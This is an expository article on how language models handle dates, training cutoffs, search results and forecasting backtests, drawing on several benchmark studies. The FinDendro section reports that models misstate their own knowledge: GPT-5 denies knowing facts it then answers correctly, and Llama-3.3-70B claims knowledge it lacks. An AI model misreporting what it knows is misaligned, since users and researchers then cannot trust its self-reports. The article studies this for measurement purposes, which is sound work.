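# How search-equipped language models handle dates, past events and the limits of their own knowledge

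## The dates a search-equipped model has to keep apart

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing that stops at some date. Its developer releases it months later, and people use it for a year or more after that, asking about prices, elections, software versions and court rulings more recent than its training data. To help with such questions, many models, called search-equipped models, can query a search engine and read the results before answering.

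Search gives the model newer text, but the model still has to work out which text is newer, whether an announced event has since happened, and what day it is. A single question can involve five different dates, and mixing up any two of them can produce a wrong answer.

### Training, release and use

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. In post-training, the developer shapes the model into an assistant. The training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, combined public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models (Anthropic, 2026). The weights don't change after training ends.

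A language model's fixed weights contain no clock, so it can only tell the current date from the text it is given. If that text doesn't include the date, a question asked on the day of release and the same question asked eleven months later give the model the same input.

Most developers therefore publish a stated cutoff, the date when a model's training data or reliable knowledge ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023, for Claude Opus 3, to January 2026, for Claude Fable 5, and says the models may not know about anything later. Some pages give two dates for one model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", although both are June 2026. A model's measured knowledge may also drop off at a different date from the stated cutoff.

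The gap between a model's training cutoff and its use starts before release and grows afterwards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and promised not to retire it before 1 September 2027. By then, its newest training text will be at least fourteen months old.

The leading models of December 2026 are a little more current than that. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's general availability on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The model's cutoff of 18 May 2026 is second-hand, from *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) in the software directory TrustList, but it is consistent with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives 30 April 2026 for the preceding model.

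Google made Gemini 4 Argon available to developers on 13 October, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November (Google, 2026). None of their release-note entries gives a cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026, but that date is for an earlier model and should not be assumed to apply to Gemini 4.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Cutoff to release | Cutoff to 6 December 2026 |
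|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 132–161 days | 159–188 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 183 days | 202 days |
| Gemini 4 (four models) | None in the release notes | 13 October to 18 November 2026 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 112–142 days | 250–280 days |

The ranges are there because "June 2026" could mean any day of that month. The gap between cutoff and release has sometimes been much longer. Google's *Gemini models* gives January 2025 as the cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google launched about ten months later, on 18 November 2025.

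An application's cutoff can also change without anyone editing the application. In October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If a programmer had written the older model's cutoff into an application's instructions, that date might now be wrong.

### One search from start to finish

The system prompt is text that the operator (the company or developer running the application) places before the conversation. It specifies the model's role and tools, and often includes today's date.

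The user's question comes next, and the model can either answer from its weights or write a search query. The query is text in a fixed format, which the surrounding software recognises and passes to a search engine. In Google's Antigravity agent, for example, the call takes the form `google_search(queries)`. If the model works from the wrong year and adds it to the query, the engine will tend to return pages from that year.

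The engine returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts, some with dates. Ranking depends largely on how well a page matches the query, so an old page that matches closely can rank above a new one that matches loosely. The same query may also return different pages in different engines. For Gemini 4 Neon, Google Cloud offers web search from Google, Parallel and Exa.

An extract is often too short to answer the question, so the model may fetch the full page. Anthropic provides a tool for this, "web fetch", separate from web search. The page's text enters the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Claude Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens (words or parts of words). Software that converts a web page to plain text may drop the line with the date, leaving the model with an undated article.

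Finally, the model either writes an answer or sends another query for more information. The answer draws on the system prompt, the question, the retrieved pages and the weights. Nothing in this process changes the weights. The next conversation starts from the same training, without the retrieved pages or anything else from this one unless the application has stored it and supplies it again.

A model that supports search may not always be able to use it. Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can disable web search, and a request that depends on it can then fail.

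### Five dates in one question

The dates that matter in this process are:

- the end of the training data, after which the weights hold no information about events
- today's date, meaning the day on which the user asks
- the publication date, when a page first appeared
- the last update, when someone most recently changed the page
- the event date, when the thing that the page describes happened or is due to happen

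The following invented example includes all five dates. On 6 December 2026 a user asks, "Is the Larkfield Tunnel open, and since when?" The model's training data ends on 30 June 2026 and includes news reports that the tunnel closed for repairs in March 2026 and that the council expected to reopen it in spring 2027.

The model searches and finds a page on the council's website. The council published the page on 14 September 2026, after the repairs had gone faster than planned, and wrote, "The tunnel will reopen on 2 November." On 20 November an employee corrected a telephone number on the page, and the website automatically added "Last updated 20 November 2026". The tunnel did reopen on 2 November.

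To answer correctly, the model has to put the dates in order. The page is newer than the training data, so its opening date of 2 November replaces spring 2027. The council wrote the sentence before 2 November, so it describes a plan and cannot show that the tunnel opened. Today is after 2 November, so the tunnel has either opened as planned or not. The update came after the planned opening, but it concerned a telephone number and doesn't show that anyone rechecked the sentence. The page therefore cannot settle whether the tunnel opened, and the model should search for a source from 2 November or later. If it finds a local newspaper report of 3 November describing the first cars going through, it can answer that the tunnel has been open since 2 November, 34 days ago.

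Five dates make ten pairs, and each pair allows its own mistake.

| Dates confused | What goes wrong | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| End of training and today | The model reasons as if it were still June | "It is closed and will reopen in November." |
| End of training and publication | The page seems no newer than the training text, so neither reopening date takes priority | "Sources disagree: November or spring 2027." |
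| End of training and last update | The model treats its own knowledge as complete up to 20 November, and finds no reopening in it | "It has not reopened." |
| End of training and event | The last event in the training text passes for the latest event, and the model does not search | "It has been closed since March." |
| Today and publication | The page seems to date from today, so "2 November" becomes the next one | "It will reopen on 2 November 2027." |
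| Today and last update | The model counts the days to 20 November | "It has been open for 18 days." |
| Today and event | An old event becomes today's news | "It reopens today." |
| Publication and last update | The words "will reopen" seem to date from 20 November, which suggests a delay | "The reopening has slipped." |
| Publication and event | The date of the announcement replaces the date of the opening | "It has been open since 14 September." |
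| Last update and event | The date of the telephone correction replaces the date of the opening | "It has been open since 20 November." |

In five of the ten rows, the user ends up believing that the tunnel is closed, each time for a different reason. A researcher cannot identify the reason from the wrong answer alone. Telling the model today's date would correct the error in the first row, but not in the row where the model mistakes the update date for the publication date. To find out why a model fails on recent events, a researcher has to vary one date while keeping the others fixed.

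### Backtests, leakage and the Brier score

The same dates determine whether a forecasting test is fair. Researchers can test a model's predictions by asking it about the future and waiting for the outcomes, which may take months. A backtest is quicker because the model forecasts resolved questions, meaning those whose outcomes are already known, as if from an earlier date.

In December 2026 a researcher could tell a model to suppose that it is 1 October, and ask for the probability that the tunnel will be open on 30 November. The test is fair only if the model has no information from after 1 October. Leakage is information from after the supposed forecast date that reaches the forecaster. It can come through search, if the model finds the newspaper report of 3 November, or through training, if the researcher uses a later model whose training data covers that November.

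A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 80%:

The tunnel is open: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
The tunnel is closed: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the error is squared, confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A forecast of 99% for something that does not happen scores about 0.98.

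Leakage makes the model's forecasting look better than it was. If the newspaper report moves the model from 80% to 99%, its score on the tunnel question improves from 0.04 to 0.0001, but only because the model has found the answer.

The stated cutoff limits which questions a researcher can safely use. For Claude Fable 5.2 on 6 December 2026, only the previous 159 days lie beyond the training data, if its June cutoff means the end of June. For GPT-6.2 Astra the figure is 202 days. The answer to a question that resolved earlier may be in the training text, even with search switched off. The supply of safe questions also shrinks with each new model. For a model with a cutoff of December 2026, every question in both of those windows would be unsafe.

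## Where a model's knowledge ends, and whether the model can tell

A model's stated cutoff is a single date, but its knowledge declines over months before it ends. To find the effective cutoff, researchers switch off search, ask the model about events from successive months, and look for the date after which its accuracy falls. This date may be earlier or later than the stated cutoff, and one model can have different effective cutoffs for different subjects.

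Asking a model what it knows is unreliable. Its self-reported cutoff, the date it gives when asked where its knowledge ends, can be off by two years. Models also deny knowing facts that they then state correctly.

### A slope of several months

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) measured how recent models' accuracy declines on questions about later months. It has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, covering economic data, industries and share prices in China and the United States. Each question is about a fact that became public that month and was hard to predict, such as an interest-rate decision. The researchers fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, falls steadily, and then flattens at a low level.

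For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026, the stated cutoff. The model is therefore less likely to know about an event from March 2026 than about one from the summer of 2025, even though both came before the cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reached its low level | Middle 90% of re-estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
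| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

The last column comes from repeating the whole estimate 1,000 times on resampled questions. For Haiku 4.5 the range is ten months wide, partly because the drop in accuracy is small, from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February. Guessing would score 25%.

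The two OpenAI models seem to know some things from after their stated cutoffs, although Sol's knowledge could extend only a few weeks past its cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and recommends using the release date as the only firm upper limit, provided the developer doesn't change the weights afterwards.

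The slope also differs by subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on questions about overall market movements, in June on industries and in August on economic policy. Li and colleagues detected no decline on individual share prices. Some developers acknowledge such differences. Google states a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 in some domains. Anthropic lists a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025 for Haiku 4.5.

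### Old text in new training data

One reason for the mismatch is that recently collected training data contains a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this by comparing how well models predict successive versions of the same documents. Their measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i:

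perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

For 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, the researchers collected one version per month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the most extreme 5% of results in each month, and averaged the rest. They treated the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. If a model predicts the 2019 version of an article better than the 2022 version, its training data probably contained more text resembling the 2019 version.

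For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the method gave March 2020, the exact date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For the RedPajama models it gave mid-2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. RedPajama's data is also public, so the researchers could check why, and they found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

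They traced the old versions to two causes. The first was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in many training sets. A 2023 crawl contains versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, because other websites copy articles and leave the copies online.

The second cause was failed deduplication. Developers run software to remove repeated text, but it can miss two copies that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers, so several old versions of an article may survive alongside one current version. The RefinedWeb dataset excludes Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found near-copies of Wikipedia articles in it.

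Comparing two versions of the Pythia model supports this account. The Pile deliberately includes its Wikipedia copy three times. In the Pythia version trained on deduplicated data, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappears and the effective cutoff is earlier. The number of copies, as well as the date of the newest one, therefore affects which version of Wikipedia a model predicts best.

The perplexity method needs the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold, and the models tested with it are now several generations old. It also finds the best-matching version of a source, which may be older than the model's most recent knowledge. RedPajama could match the Wikipedia of 2019 most closely and still have learned some facts from 2022. Later researchers therefore mostly ask models questions about dated events, although *Do Language Models Consistently Encode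 the Current Year?* (2026) still draws on the perplexity method. It takes the effective cutoffs of eight models from Cheng and colleagues and adds five more measured with the same code.

### Whether recent months are thinly covered

Another possible reason for the slope is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. The Larkfield Tunnel in the earlier example closed in March 2026. Training data that ends in June 2026 could include only about three months of reports on the closure. Data collected two years later could also include council minutes, engineering reports and an encyclopedia article. Taskade, a software company, gives this explanation in its guide to knowledge cutoffs, noting that there is less about the last months before a cutoff than about years that people have had time to discuss.

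The explanation is plausible, and some measurements fit it. *NeoQA* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes and found that its scores dropped sharply for news from around March 2023, nine months before the model's reported cutoff. *Dated Data* found that models best fit the versions of a document that have the most copies in the training data, so the amount of text matters.

But a shortage of recent text can have other causes. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that accuracy on daily news questions fell faster after September 2021 in every model it tested. It suggests that older periods are over-represented in common training sets and that many websites began blocking web crawlers after ChatGPT became popular. If recent text is scarce only because writing takes time to accumulate, a model trained two years later should know the thin months well, but if websites have blocked crawlers,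 that model may still have too little text about them.

A direct test would count the documents about each month's events in an open training set and compare those counts with a model's accuracy on the same events. None of these studies did that, though it is possible with the Olmo models, because their developer, Ai2, publishes the training data and lets researchers check which versions of a document were included. Late accumulation is a reasonable hypothesis about the slope, but so far it has less evidence behind it than old copies and failed deduplication do.

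### Breaks in knowledge of the news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions about the news to find where a model's knowledge ends. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 by hand. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having read the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. One question they kept was who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

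Each model answered all the questions in its own words and was told to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters. The researchers put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm that looks for breaks. It divides the sequence into segments so that the scores in each one lie close to their average, and adds a penalty for every extra break so that it doesn't treat random variation as a change in knowledge.

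The table gives some of the results for the 35 models they tested.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
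| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

A single cutoff date can mislead because a model's knowledge may decline in stages. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Only the second drop is close to the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text.

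Sonnet 4 also declined more questions in the second period (46.8%) than in the first (28.7%), which complicates that reading. If a refusal scores 0, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods, so the February 2023 break reflects more refusals rather than worse answers. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the model knew less about the later period and declined accordingly, or whether post-training made it more cautious about recent events.

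The first break also falls on the same date in models from AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. These nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a first round of data collection in the same month. One possible shared cause is that websites began blocking data collection after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Slow accumulation of text is a weaker explanation, at least for Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, whose training data extended about two years beyond the break. Harder questions from 2023 onwards could also produce the break, but Grok-4 scored steadily at about 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024, so any change in difficulty was too small to affect the strongest model.

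Refusal rates after the last break ranged from 13% for the small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that declines almost everything after a given date may have no knowledge of that period, or it may have learned to refuse during post-training. A model that rarely declines is more likely to invent an answer.

### Self-reported cutoffs

LLMLagBench's dates are precise enough to compare for 33 models. The self-reported cutoff is earlier than the last measured break in 21 of them, later in nine and the same in three. GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported cutoff is September 2021, two years before its measured break and nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI states.

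GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has a stated cutoff of September 2021. When asked for their own cutoffs, GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 also gave that date, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. This is probably because later models are trained on web text that includes a lot of writing about ChatGPT and its cutoff. A model's weights hold no list of training documents and their dates, so the model has to produce its cutoff date the same way it produces any other fact.

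The four Meta models in the test gave exactly the dates Meta publishes, but those dates were three to nine months later than the models' last measured breaks. This too suggests that a self-reported cutoff comes from what the developer or others have written rather than from an inspection of what the model knows.

A model's stated and documented cutoffs sometimes match its behaviour. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that gave October 2023 as its cutoff, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowledge of anything from November 2023 onwards. But a denial doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, so a test has to ask for the fact itself and, separately, whether the model knows it.

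### What models know and what they claim to know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did this with a benchmark called FinDendro. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026:

- 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price
- 540 month-end share prices of large companies
- 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which it could raise, lower or leave unchanged

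The correct answer is always the value first published, even if it was later revised. Each fact appears in three tasks. In the first, the model picks the value from a list of options, which for inflation in June 2023 are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The second task lists each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, so a single choice shows both the model's answer and whether it claims to know it. This task has two wordings, one asking the model to recall the value and the other to predict it. The third task repeats the prediction wording but tells the model to assume that it is the last day of the previous month, here 31 May 2023.

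Many of the answers would be easy to guess without remembering them. Economic figures often change little, and for 47% of the numerical facts a model could find the right option by choosing the one closest to the previous month's value. Qian and colleagues left those facts out when measuring knowledge, which reduced the numerical facts to 1,007. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they scored the three outcomes separately and averaged the results. A model that always answers "unchanged" then gets one third. Chance accuracy across the 1,340 remaining facts is:

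(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The results below use the recall wording. The first column covers the 1,340 controlled facts and the second covers all 2,226, so the difference between them is approximate.

| Model | Answered correctly | Claimed to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
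| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The claims carry some information, since all four larger models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, even when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period. A denial is much less useful. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 61% of the facts it denied knowing, more than twice the chance rate. By contrast, the two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance.

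The gap was widest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it 5% of the time. For instance, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct figure, $55.51.

The multiple-choice format could explain part of this gap. A person who remembers that Intel shares cost about $55 that winter could pick $55.51 from four options and still truthfully say they didn't know the closing price. GPT-5's denials may therefore be less inaccurate than they look. In a backtest, though, even an approximate memory of the outcome is leakage.

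Qian and colleagues tested whether a researcher could clean a backtest by keeping only the facts that a model denies knowing. In the period GPT-5's knowledge covers, this filter kept 46% of the facts, but the model still answered 75% of those it kept correctly, compared with 33% after that period. The filter worked better for Llama-3.3-70B, leaving accuracy at 31%, but it discarded 78% of the facts.

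### Claims that outlast knowledge

FinDendro also gives each model two end dates, one for its knowledge and one for its claims. Qian and colleagues set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. Knowledge ends in the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above it:

threshold = 0.27 + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − 0.27)

A model that scored 67% in the earlier years would have a threshold of 47%. A model's claims end in the last quarter when the share of facts it claims to know is still above half the 2015–2020 level.

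GPT-5 had above-chance accuracy and claimed knowledge until the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge for one quarter longer than they had it, and Llama-3.3-70B for seven. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. Its stated and self-reported cutoffs were even later, both in December 2023.

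Users who rely on Llama's mistaken claims may accept wrong figures for 2022. Researchers may mistake GPT-5's memory for forecasting skill if they rely on its false denials.

### Telling a model to answer from an earlier date

The third task tests whether a model sets its later knowledge aside when told that today's date is an earlier one. Forecasting researchers often use a cutoff instruction for the same purpose.

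With the date added, the share of facts that GPT-5 labeled as already known fell from 39% to 1%. The share also fell for GPT-4o, from 33% to 4%, and for Llama-3.3-70B, from 63% to almost nothing, but it rose for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 37% to 46%. Accuracy didn't change much for any of the four models. GPT-5's went from 76% to 75%.

The instruction therefore changed the label on the answer but not the answer itself. Within the period it knew about, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For later months, its accuracy under the same instruction was 39%. A researcher who saw only the 82% figure would greatly overestimate the model's forecasting ability.

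Training a model only on text from before a fixed date should avoid the problem, because later facts never enter the weights. Qian and colleagues tested 11 such models from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with training cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models were small, with about 1 to 1.5 billion weights in the two larger families. They often chose the first option whatever the question, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers.

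Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after the training cutoffs, with no difference distinguishable from zero. These models show no sign of knowing about events after their cutoffs, but they know too little about earlier events for the test to show where their knowledge ends. No one has yet tested whether a large model with a strict cutoff would describe its own knowledge accurately.

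### Why measured cutoffs disagree

An effective cutoff depends partly on the questions and the threshold. FinDendro puts the end of Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge in mid-2021, while LLMLagBench finds the model's last break in September 2023. Both can be right, because a model may be able to name the winner of a 2022 election but not give the ten-year Treasury rate for the same month. FinDendro covers only one country and three kinds of financial fact, so its dates shouldn't be applied to medicine, law or general news.

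Changing the threshold can affect the results as much as changing the subject. When Qian and colleagues lowered their threshold from one half to one third of the distance above chance, GPT-5's boundary moved by at most one calendar quarter, but the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims grew from one quarter to six. Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, so that finding depends less on the threshold.

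Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, used another method, giving a model only a date and asking repeatedly for the market outcome. The paper defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last month for which its measured tendency to recall the outcome exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the seven models with a usable result and an official cutoff, five had knowledge that ended three to eight months before that cutoff, one matched it, and one went a month past it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the method gave October 2024, four months before FinCutBench's estimate of February 2025, though still well inside FinCutBench's range of July 2024 to April 2025.

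Because a model can eliminate unlikely options in a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer, Li and colleagues also asked four models to state companies' quarterly earnings per share from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the true figure for 87% of results disclosed before its multiple-choice accuracy began to decline, and for 31% of those disclosed after that accuracy reached its low level. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell only from 40% to 30%, and an older comparison model fell by almost as much on the same questions. The effective cutoff found with multiple choice therefore also appeared clearly in free recall for Sol, but not for Haiku.

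The evidence on whether models can tell what they know also comes from older models than the evidence on what they know. FinDendro's four larger models, GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, are well behind the leading models of December 2026. FinCutBench covers newer models, but its main test makes them choose among four answers and doesn't measure whether they can tell what they know. GPT-5 tends to deny knowing things it can answer, and GPT-6.2 Astra may or may not do the same.

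A plain question can also fail to reveal what a model knows. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative divisions. Many gave the old place names when asked without context, but could give the new ones when the question mentioned the reform. Testing only with plain questions would place their effective cutoff too early, while mentioning the reform would overstate how well they serve someone who types in an old address. The researchers suggest that models may default to the old names because there is more older text, but they didn't measure the training data.

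## How a model settles what year it is

A model that isn't told the date still has to write as if from a particular year. It describes events from some years in the past tense and events from later years in the future tense, and it usually names a year if a user asks what year it is. The year it names can differ from the year its tenses imply. Stating the date in the system prompt often changes the year it names but has little effect on its tenses.

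Most of the evidence for this comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, a study of small open models by Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University. They measured both years, looked for the computations that produce them, and tried three ways of changing them.

### The tense test

The researchers gave a model the words "In [year] there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. After "In 1960 there", a model should favour "was" or "were". The associative year is the first year in the tested range for which the combined probability of "is", "are" and "will" is higher than that of "was" and "were". Present and future forms are grouped because the present tense can also describe a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

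Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | was | were | is | are | will | Past total | Present and future total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| In 2022 there | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| In 2023 there | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| In 2024 there | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

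The past forms are more probable than the other verb forms through 2022 and less probable from 2023 on, so the associative year is 2023. The remaining 7% in each row belongs to other words. In the real models, the five verb forms together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

Van Adrichem and colleagues got similar results with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". The facts a model gave were a much poorer guide to the year than the tenses it used. The researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, for the most recent winner, host or office-holder in 18 recurring events and posts. Before post-training, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and an older one 81% of the time. A model's tenses can therefore imply 2023 while its facts date from several years earlier.

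### Where the associative year comes from

The main test covered 13 base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained. The associative year differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years earlier for eight, and was a year later for one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has training data up to December 2023 and an associative year of 2022.

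The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The comparison is a little unfair because that method estimates the date of the best-matching version of Wikipedia, not of the newest training text. Adding a month to the tense prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but gave a date of January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B, five years after its cutoff.

Because Ai2 publishes OLMo 2's training data, Van Adrichem and colleagues could check whether the associative year follows from ordinary patterns in the text. Ai2 pretrained the model first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. In samples of both, the researchers counted which verbs followed the exact words "In [year] there" and how often each verb appeared in the same sentence as "in [year]". They then applied the definition of the associative year to the counts.

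| Source of the estimate | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase in the training text | 2020 | 2024 |
| Verb and year in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The models' associative years moved later as their training text did, then stayed about the same through post-training. This is good evidence that the associative year comes from how people write about past and future years. A model can acquire an associative year without any information about when the model will be used.

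### Where the declared year comes from

The declared year is the year a model names when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it with ten prompts, averaging the answers and rounding to the nearest year. Base models continued phrases such as "Today, the year is", and post-trained models answered questions such as "As of today, what is the year?"

A base model does not consistently name the same year when prompted for the current one. OLMo 2 1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned an average probability of only 6% to the year it named. After Ai2 fine-tuned it on example conversations, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. Later post-training changed its answers very little.

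The researchers repeated this fine-tuning with altered conversations to find out why. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data, the model still answered consistently, but it named 2021, with an average probability of 19%. When they kept all the examples and shifted the years in them by a fixed amount, the year the model named shifted by almost exactly that amount. Practice at following instructions therefore makes the answers consistent, while the years in the conversations largely determine which year the model names.

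In a deployed assistant, a date in the prompt, which the user may not see, can override this default. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) showed that GPT-5.1 had access to the date even when the researchers left the system prompt empty, because the provider inserted it. An inserted date can also be wrong. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes research code in which an old software library made Llama 3.2's standard prompt fall back to 26 July 2024. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal test by a software company, five of ten models chose 2024, while two others cited timestamps from March 2026. Researchers measuring a model's trained default have to check for such dates first.

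Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the date given to a model affects its answers to questions unrelated to time. They tried every date in 2024 on nine open models, and accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better than another. Rewording the system prompt caused as much variation in accuracy as changing the date in the one model where they compared the two, so the effect looks like general sensitivity to the prompt rather than a sense of time.

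### Different pathways inside the model

As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find out how OLMo 2 7B uses a year to choose a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues ran it on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2040, there". They searched for a single direction in the activations that carries information about tense, then copied the value along that direction from the 2040 run into the 1960 run. If they had found the right direction, the model should continue the 1960 prompt as if 1960 were in the future.

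They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Copying values along a random direction gave the intended tense only 14% of the time, which is how often the two prompts required the same tense anyway. The search also failed in a model with random weights.

Numbers from arithmetic problems, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", worked as substitutes for years more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but not in later ones. The model seems to process any four-digit number as a possible year at first and to use the context later.

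For the declared year, the researchers switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and measured the effect on the year it produced. They used four kinds of prompt:

- "What is the current year?"
- "Current year:"
- "What is the date today?"
- "Date today:"

The layers and words that mattered varied from one kind to another. The first word of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the tense test, switching off parts of the model consistently had the largest effect at the year itself in early layers and at the final word in later ones.

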